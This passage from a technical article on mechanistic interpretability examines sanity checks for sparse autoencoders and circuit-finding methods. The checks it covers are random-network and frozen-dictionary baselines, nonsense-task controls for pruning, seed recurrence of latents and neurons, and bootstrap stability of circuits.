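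A defender of SAEs can therefore accept the result and argue that the SAE correctly found real structure, although that structure came from the text. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* takes roughly this position and attributes part of the result to the auto-interpretability procedure. One of Heap and colleagues' experiments supports the point about the procedure. They made an SAE much worse by giving it a small dictionary and letting only four latents be active at a time. Its reconstructions deteriorated, but its auto-interpretability score hardly changed. So the score was insensitive to the quality of the SAE as well as to whether the network had been trained.

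Two earlier studies had found a clear difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) reported that auto-interpretability scores separated them well in one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because rare words often correspond to specific concepts. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare in the data, so an SAE gets less help from the input. Whether a method passes the randomisation test depends partly on the data, as it does for saliency maps.

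The failed check is therefore weaker evidence about a single latent than it first appears. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. A "trainers" latent in a trained model may describe the model's activations well, but its high score isn't a reason to think that the model computed anything, because a latent from an untrained model can score just as high.

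### Random directions in the sparse autoencoder

Another option is to keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time in the main comparison. The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

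- In the Frozen Decoder, every latent has a random direction that never changes, and only the encoder learns.
- In the Frozen Encoder, random weights fix which inputs each latent responds to. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions start out random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

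They scored all of these in four ways. Explained variance measures reconstruction, where 1 is perfect. For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict which of 100 texts would activate that latent. For probing, the researchers picked the latent that best separated examples of a concept from other texts and measured how accurately it classified them. Guessing would score 0.5 on both the interpretability and probing tests. For editing, they changed latents to alter one fact in the model's output but not others, such as placing Paris in Japan while keeping French as the language of its inhabitants. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

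The paper's summary says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures do not all belong to the same baseline. The editing score comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder and the probing score from a Frozen Decoder. The results look rather different in order of how much freedom the directions had. These are for one common type of SAE, called BatchTopK:

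| How far each direction could move | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any distance (fully trained) | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 37 degrees (cosine 0.8) | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 26 degrees (cosine 0.9) | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 18 degrees (cosine 0.95) | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Not at all (Frozen Decoder) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

An angle of 37 degrees may not sound like much, but it leaves a good deal of room in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations. Let r be a latent's random starting direction. If the latent moves as far as the limit allows, its new direction is:

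d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here u can be any direction at right angles to r. In a space this large, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so nearly every feature is almost at right angles to r. The latent can therefore turn towards almost any feature and reach a similarity of about 0.6 with it. Even the closest of 73,728 purely random directions would usually have a similarity below 0.1.

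Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the Soft-Frozen Decoder must succeed by combining nearly random directions rather than learning meaningful ones. The calculation rules out a close match between a latent and a feature, but not a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough to be useful, especially as the encoder is free to learn when each latent should be active. The baseline is therefore better described as a restricted SAE than as a random one.

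The researchers chose 0.8 because, in one ordinary SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against 0.86 at the end, and most directions had barely moved by then. They hypothesise that SAEs learn mostly by making small adjustments to a random starting dictionary. If they are right, the Soft-Frozen Decoder's success is evidence about how SAEs learn, but not evidence that learning makes no difference.

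The strictly frozen baselines are better null models, and they mostly score lower. Without any movement, explained variance falls by about half and editing drops from 0.72 to 0.56. The Frozen Encoder scores 0.64 on editing and 0.48 on explained variance. It also does much worse on interpretability: only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder averages 0.88. So the learned parts of an SAE contribute to three of the four scores, though a little learning seems enough for two of them.

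Probing is the exception. A completely fixed random dictionary scored 0.669, slightly higher than the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and one whose random directions were drawn to match the overall spread of the real activations scored 0.692. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 latents will align with almost any concept by chance. A paper that presents a single latent as a model's "sentiment feature" because it classifies reviews well should therefore report how well the best random latent classifies them.

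Korznikov and colleagues repeated most of the measurements with three random seeds, at another layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Three seeds are too few to conclude that the remaining comparisons were ties.

The editing scores outside layer 12 of Gemma are hard to interpret. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the target fact and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.5, and fully trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53. One frozen SAE on Llama had broken down, with zero explained variance and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for its fully trained counterpart, so the near-tie reflects a fault in the measurement rather than a fact about SAEs.

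Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. In a separate experiment on artificial data, though, most of the SAE types they tested reconstructed the data fairly well while missing most of the planted features. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and comparing the results on each metric separately. That seems right, given how differently the four metrics behaved, but the strictly frozen baselines should count for more than the soft one when the question is whether an SAE has learned anything.

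### Circuits for a task the network never learned

Another control is to run the circuit search method on a task the network does not perform. If the method still returns a small, accurate circuit, then the circuits it finds for real tasks need evidence beyond their accuracy.

In 2025, Gao and colleagues proposed weight-sparse transformers, which they train with nearly all weights held at zero so that the few remaining connections are easier to trace. They then find circuits by pruning, in which an optimiser learns which nodes to ablate so that few remain and error on the task stays low. A researcher who replicated the work in 2026 confirmed that sparse models usually gave smaller circuits than ordinary ones, and that the circuits looked interpretable. But the pruning step did badly when he tested whether its circuits matched the original model.

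One real task was to continue sentences such as "when Rita went home," with the right pronoun. In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

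A likely explanation is that nodes in the full network often cancel each other out. The network represents the gender of names because this is useful for its ordinary task, and some of its nodes happen to make "is" or "when" more likely while others make them less likely. By ablating the right nodes, an optimiser can make an arbitrary word depend on gender, so choosing what to remove is a form of training. Earlier work on vision tasks had found that networks with random weights could perform well with suitable masks.

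The circuits for real tasks had related faults. One attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name in the full model, but attended equally to every token in the pruned circuit. It still worked because the only nodes still feeding it responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In another circuit, a node was active on male names in the full model but, after pruning, responded to female names with the opposite sign. Labelling these nodes from the pruned circuit would have given a wrong description of the full model.

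The clearest mismatch between pruned circuits and the full model came from a simplified version of indirect object identification (IOI). The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The two names always differed in gender in the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model mostly gave the right answer when both names had the same gender, with an average probability of 0.81, so it cannot have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low error on the original prompts, but many of the resulting circuits were wrong almost every time on same-gender prompts.

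These experiments are evidence against the pruning method, but they leave open whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. The nonsense circuit was three times the size of the real one, so the real task was at least easier for the search. The replication ablated nodes by setting them to zero because this gave the smallest circuits. Replacing them with their averages might have been more faithful, but would have required around 100 nodes even for matching pronouns to names.

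The risk of finding an artefact is greatest for methods that optimise a circuit directly for its score. Wang and colleagues selected heads for the IOI circuit by their effects in the otherwise intact model, which makes an artefact less likely. For a pruned circuit, a good control is to run the same search on a nonsense task and report how many nodes that circuit needed. A comparison with random sets of components is easier to pass, because nobody has optimised the random sets to perform the task.

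## Repeating the work with other random seeds

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the directions in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) stay close to their random starting points. If so, training a second SAE on the same network from a different random seed should produce a different dictionary, which researchers can check. They can also retrain the network from another seed and look for the same mechanism. A finding that fails either check "depends on the seed", but each failure casts doubt on a different claim.

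When researchers retrain only the SAE, the network stays the same, so any difference between the dictionaries comes from the SAE. Such differences cast doubt on the claim that a latent is one of the network's own features. When researchers retrain the network itself, the two networks may work differently. If GPT-2 small retrained from another seed had no name mover heads, that would be evidence against the broad claim that transformers in general identify indirect objects this way, but not against Wang and colleagues' account of the original model.

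### Matching latents between two runs

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 512 in one run has no reason to correspond to latent 512 in another. Researchers pair them by cosine similarity, usually between the decoder vectors (the dictionary directions) and sometimes also between the encoder vectors. Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
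|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

If we match each latent in run A to its nearest neighbour in run B, A1 and A2 both go to B1. At a threshold of 0.7, all three latents count as found again, although run B has no separate latent for A2. A one-to-one assignment avoids this. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total similarity, which here is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.25. A2 and B2 have a similarity of 0.40, which is below the threshold, so only two of the three latents count as shared.

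The two methods nearly agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the sets of latents that each method matched and found a Jaccard index of 0.978. The threshold matters more. A similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions in so large a space are almost never that close, so a match is very unlikely to be chance. But 45 degrees is still a loose standard for calling two latents the same.

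### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP block in Pythia-160M. The training data and its order were the same, and only the starting weights differed. A latent counted as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

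They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. Even with nine in total, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unmatched latents looked like good features. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. The latent it was paired with in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Latents that recurred in more runs had higher explanation scores on average, but latents with good explanations did not always recur.

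The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or let more latents be active at once, and it rose with longer training. They mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents on each input. Older designs, which discourage activity by penalising the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), gave more consistent dictionaries.

This probably explains much of the contrast with an earlier result. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reported that 94% of latents had a counterpart in another GPT-2 SAE of the same size. Those SAEs used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. The test was also easier to pass, because it compared only the decoder vectors and did not require a one-to-one match.

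A more repeatable dictionary can be a less accurate description of the network. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAE types with the same dictionary size on one layer of GPT-2. With the L1 penalty, 81% of latents reappeared in nearly every run, versus 52% for TopK at about the same sparsity. But the L1 version explained less of the variance in the activations (83% versus 89%).

### Latents that return only as a group

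A comparison of two runs cannot distinguish a latent that nearly always recurs from one that did so by luck. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For every latent in one run, they estimated a reappearance probability:

p = (number of other runs that contain a match) / 95

The average was about 0.75, which means that two runs typically had about three quarters of their latents in common. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the model, the part of the network, the dictionary size and the matching rule all differed. Most latents were near one extreme or the other. About 52% were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same configuration, so these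 shares are approximate.)

The unstable share was 0.5% for a layer of Gemma-2-2B and 47% for one large dictionary on Pythia-160M. At layer 4 of GPT-2, it fell from 22% to 9% when the dictionary became four times as large, although Paulo and Belrose had suggested that SAEs diverge as they get larger. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents in the main GPT-2 setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

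Unstable latents also contributed less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions when it ran on the reconstructed activations. According to their explanations, unstable latents tended to track spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable ones more often tracked phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose.

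It would be natural to conclude that the unstable latents are noise. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many of them are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. Suppose that one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with these directions:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

A second SAE describes it with these:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

No direction in the second set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the first, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs have no directions in common. Yet each set can reproduce every point in the region (a subspace), so the second SAE has recovered it without recovering any of the individual directions.

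To look for this in the real SAEs, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one run, then applied it to another. The classifier did about as well on the second run as on the first, with an F1 score of around 0.7 (F1 combines the share of unstable latents found with the share of latents labelled unstable that really were, and 1 is perfect). Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in the same part of the space each time. The main directions among one run's unstable latents also accounted well for those in other runs.

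That second result, that unstable latents share a region, is fairly secure, but it narrows down what the network represents only a little because the region is large. By the paper's measure, the unstable latents occupy the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of the variance of directions scattered evenly through the whole space.

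Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the directions they learned in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. So sharing a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, though the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove that it causes every unstable latent in a language model.

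### Latents that recur but are not basic units

Even if every latent reappeared in every run, the dictionary might not list the network's basic features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into simpler ones. They found 94% overlap between runs, which suggests that dictionaries of a fixed size are nearly unique, but their SAEs were neither complete nor atomic.

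Stitching tests an SAE's completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to it. If an added latent repeats what the smaller SAE already covers, the reconstruction usually gets worse, because the same information is counted twice. If it adds something missing, the reconstruction improves. In one comparison, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. Adding all 657 reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

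To test whether the latents were atomic, the researchers trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and its parts may not be atomic either, since it is itself an SAE. Still, the results show that many latents have a simpler structure that is not visible in the original dictionary.

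A latent that appears with every seed can still be an artefact, because the training objective rewards using few latents at once. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. If the dictionary has nine latents, it can have one for each combination and use only that one. Every seed may then produce a "blue square" latent, although the network has no such feature.

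### Retraining the network

Studies that compare separately trained language models have mostly used small ones, because each extra run means training a whole model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium that differed only in their seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons in the other copies that were active in the same places. They subtracted a baseline, because with thousands of neurons to choose from, some correlation is bound to be high:

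excess correlation = highest correlation with a neuron in the other model − highest correlation after randomly mixing the neurons in each of that model's layers

They averaged this over the four other copies and called a neuron universal if the result exceeded 0.5. Only 1.2% of neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4.2% in GPT-2 small qualified. Many of these had simple roles. For example, 18 letters of the alphabet each had a universal neuron that responded to the letter and to tokens starting with it. Despite the low percentages, the networks could still compute the same things using different combinations of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues take the percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour.

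Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, returned to the five small models at earlier stages of training and found that the share of universal neurons grew from 4.7% to 5.7%. They also report that ablating all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. The result for the other neurons is hard to believe as it stands, because they make up about 94% of the total and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could not identify indirect objects without its later MLP blocks.

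Comparing neurons says little about which algorithm each network uses. The best-known evidence on that question comes from small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 plus 3 is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59. The networks placed the numbers around a circle, as on a clock, but then used one of two algorithms. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the point midway between the two numbers and works out the answer from the slice of the circle in which it falls. For a single circle with spacing w, the logits for a candidate answer c are:

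Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas give their highest value when c is the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, the factor is 0 and every c gets the same score. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one network, accuracy was 33% with only one circle kept and 91% with three.

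The factor also lets researchers tell the algorithms apart, because it makes the correct answer's logit depend on the distance between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits. The Clock formula explained about 75%, so a researcher who had tried only the Clock would have found a fairly good fit for the wrong algorithm.

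The network that used the Pizza algorithm had constant attention, while a similar one with ordinary attention used the Clock, so the main contrast is between architectures rather than seeds. However, Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can also change which algorithm it learns. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

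McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these two algorithms are versions of a single method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of regularly or almost regularly spaced numbers, and the network combines a few such sets to single out the answer.

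Whether a mechanism recurs therefore depends partly on how abstractly researchers describe it, and a vague enough description will fit every successful network. They all "add numbers modulo 59", for example, but that explains nothing. McCracken and colleagues' account is specific enough to predict that the number of different spacings in a network grows with the logarithm of the modulus, which they confirmed over a wide range of moduli.

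There is less evidence about circuits in language models. Hu and colleagues cite research by Tigges and colleagues (2024) in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine copies of Pythia-14M to test separately whether heads that help resolve ambiguous words appear at the same stage of training and whether they appear in the same place. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes four small models whose attention heads had a very similar large-scale organisation. The models also differed in ways the researchers could not explain, because they had examined only one closely.

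### What recurrence is evidence for

A circuit found in one network can be real even if no other network has it. The evidence for it comes from interventions on that network, and retraining with another seed doesn't change those results. A latent that appears in only one SAE can also correspond to something real, because each SAE has a limited number of latents and the others may have left that feature out. Researchers can test such a latent by ablating it in the network. Until they do, the fact that it didn't recur is a good reason not to present it as one of the network's own units.

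A result can recur across seeds because of a bias that every run shares, so even a method whose output doesn't depend on the network can be perfectly consistent. Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same maps for trained and random networks, so its maps would also be similar across any number of retrained networks. A probe that only detects words like "terrible" would also give consistent results.

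Sometimes the runs even share a seed. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) found good matches between latents in SAEs trained on adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using the public Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. They think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed, which would fit Korznikov and colleagues' suspicion.

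Repeating the seed test on a null model can help separate real structure from a shared bias. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high auto-interpretability scores. In this setting, the text and the SAE's training procedure could not produce the stable latents without a trained network. Stability is therefore more informative than the auto-interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues criticised, but it does not rule out "blue square" latents, which depend on both the trained network and the sparsity pressure.

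### How many runs to use and what to report

| Study | What the researchers compared | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 | 96 |
| Paulo and Belrose | SAEs on Pythia-160M | 9 |
| *Start Making Sense(s)* | Pythia-14M | 9 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | 5 of each |
| Nandan and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 5 |
| *Embryology of a Language Model* | A small language model | 4 |

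Five runs can show that a result varies, but they give little evidence about any single latent. A latent with an even chance of reappearing in each run would be absent from all four other runs about 6% of the time, so hundreds of latents in a dictionary of 16,384 could be mislabelled as orphans. With eight other runs, the chance falls to 0.4%. Estimating the average share of latents that recur takes fewer runs, because the estimate pools thousands of latents.

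Random controls also need several seeds. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared ablating a claimed circuit with ablating random heads from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, the one random set in the original analysis gave a score of 36%, but eight further sets averaged 8%. In OLMo 1B, another language model, all the random sets gave nearly the same score. The paper recommends at least five seeds whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

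Researchers should also say what the seed controlled. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found SAE training robust across two seeds that determined both the starting weights and the data samples, whereas Paulo and Belrose varied only the starting weights. Bootstrapping the prompts measures a different source of variation. Researchers should report the results of every run, including the bad ones, along with the matching rule and the share of matches at several thresholds. For the five GPT-2 small models, lowering the cut-off for a universal neuron from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share of neurons that count as universal from 2.4% to 11.3%.

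## Changing the prompts and the data

Researchers can also keep the network, the method and the seed fixed and change only the text. Wang and colleagues found the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit with 15 sentence templates, and researchers often name a latent after reading a few dozen examples. Either kind of finding might hold only for the text the researchers used.

Resampling draws new datasets from the existing prompts, which shows whether researchers had enough of them. Rewording changes the phrasing of each prompt but keeps its meaning. Moving to a new format or domain is a bigger change, such as swapping the order of the names in IOI prompts or replacing film reviews with legal documents. This tests how widely the claim applies.

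Whichever change they make, researchers should first check that the full model can still do the task. If GPT-2 small can't complete the new sentences, the circuit's failure to complete them is little evidence of an artefact. A circuit that fails where the full model succeeds, as many of the pruned pronoun circuits did, is much more suspicious.

### Bootstrapping a circuit

The bootstrap treats a dataset as a stand-in for all the prompts that researchers could have used. They draw n prompts at random with replacement from the original n, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. They run the whole circuit search on this new dataset, repeat this many times, and compare the circuits.

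Suppose a search scores four connections on four prompts and keeps the three with the highest averages:

| Connection | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

The circuit is {a, b, c}. Suppose a bootstrap dataset contains prompt 1 twice, prompts 2 and 4 once each, and prompt 3 not at all. The averages for a and b stay the same, but c falls to 0.20 and d rises to about 0.43, so the circuit becomes {a, b, d}. Leaving out prompt 3 was enough to remove connection c, which mattered mainly on that prompt.

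The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits A and B overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here the circuits share two connections and contain four distinct connections in total, so J = 2/4 = 0.5. The index is lower than the fraction of each circuit's connections that also appear in the other, which is 2/3 in this example. For two circuits of equal size, that fraction is 2J/(1 + J). With many bootstrap datasets, researchers calculate J for every pair of circuits and report the average.

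### How much circuits vary between datasets

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) applied this test to IOI, greater-than, and subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to match a noun). They used GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of it that Meta had trained further to follow instructions.

They began with the scores of individual connections. In GPT-2 small, they patched every connection exactly, one prompt at a time, and the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. With EAP, the fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The approximation therefore adds noise to effects that already vary considerably between prompts.

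Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is precise enough to classify connections with very large or negligible effects, but not those near the cutoff, where a slight change in the average can add a connection to the circuit or remove it.

Méloux and colleagues then searched for circuits with EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets for each task. They also repeated the search on new datasets from the same kind of source and on paraphrased prompts, except that they did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, which were too simple. The average Jaccard indices were:

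| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject-verb, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject-verb, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
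| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages in the last row are not quite comparable, because the paraphrase average excludes subject-verb agreement, the task whose circuits were most stable under the bootstrap. For the five combinations with all three results, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. An index of 0.43 means two circuits of equal size share about 60% of their connections.

Many of the unstable circuits were also inaccurate. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits from the two Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on 66% and 69% of prompts. A circuit that is wrong so often is a poor description of the model whether or not it is stable, so these results are mainly evidence against the search method. The result for GPT-2 small is more worrying because its IOI circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts, yet pairs of them shared only about 80% of their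 connections on average.

### Why rewording changed the circuits less than resampling

New wording disturbed the circuits less than repeating and omitting some of the old prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the individual connections fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in phrasing. A simpler reason may also be that bootstrapping changes how much each prompt counts. A bootstrap dataset may omit a prompt with an unusually large effect or count it three times, whereas a paraphrased dataset keeps that prompt's normal weight if it contains one version of every original prompt.

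This doesn't explain why the new datasets also gave more stable circuits. The bootstrap simulates drawing a fresh dataset of the same size, so both tests should produce about the same amount of variation, but the average index was 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 for the new datasets.

The error rates suggest that the datasets differed in some other way. For Llama on IOI, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but only 15% in the test with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference. The new datasets may have been larger, or their prompts may have been easier for the method. The experiment shows that circuits can be very unstable under the bootstrap, but it is weak evidence that wording matters less than sampling.

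Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and say this proposal needs wider discussion. Of the eight combinations in the table, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes.

A single threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. Depending on the method's settings, the IOI circuits in Llama-Instruct had between 3 and 12 connections. If two circuits of seven connections differ in just one, they share six of the eight connections found in either, so J is 0.75. For two circuits of 100 connections, the same difference gives 0.98. The index also gives every connection equal weight, so it can't distinguish a circuit with a stable core and a few interchangeable extras from one whose important parts keep changing. Researchers can show which connections are stable by reporting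 how often each one appears across the bootstrap datasets.

Passing the test means that more prompts of the same kind would probably give a similar circuit. It doesn't show that the circuit is right. If every prompt in the original dataset permits the same shortcut, every bootstrap dataset will permit it too, and the search may find the same wrong circuit each time.

### Different circuits with the same function

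A low Jaccard index shows that two circuits contain different connections, but they might still do the same thing. To find out, researchers can find a circuit on one set of prompts and test it on another.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and the first five again, then has to produce the sixth. Because the task is the same whether the words are common or rare, they drew the words from four bands according to how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, and added a control condition with a natural mixture of frequencies.

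The search for circuits used ACDC, an algorithm that patches connections and removes those whose effect on the output is below a threshold. Running it on three new samples of words for each combination of five Pythia models and five conditions produced 75 circuits.

The average Jaccard index between circuits from different bands was 0.76 in the smallest model but only 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more, a statistically reliable but very small difference. Most of the variation came from running ACDC again on a new sample, so the low overlap in the largest model is not good evidence that it handles rare and common words with different circuits.

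The circuits also worked on words from other bands. Excluding the smallest model, which was bad at the task, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on the band they came from and 86% to 95% on the others. Even the connections that ACDC had selected in only one band were useful in all of them. In the largest model, adding these connections to the ones that all conditions shared raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point.

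Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. They attribute it to the network having redundant routes for the same information, as in the two-node network with A and B, with small differences in the data determining which routes ACDC keeps. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. So when searches disagree, keeping the connections that most of them found is better than relying on any single search.

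A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one, so the researchers also built a positive control. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. In those models, the same analysis found circuits that differed in both function and structure.

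In the largest model, however, circuits from rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. The asymmetry did not appear in a subject-verb agreement task, which supports their explanation. They did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so some specialisation could exist there.

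These findings make the low bootstrap scores of Méloux and colleagues less alarming in one respect, since circuits that share few connections can still have the same function. They also suggest that EAP-IG caused some of the instability. On the copying task, EAP-IG circuits the same size as the ACDC ones were at most 15% accurate in the four larger models.

### Different mechanisms for different formats

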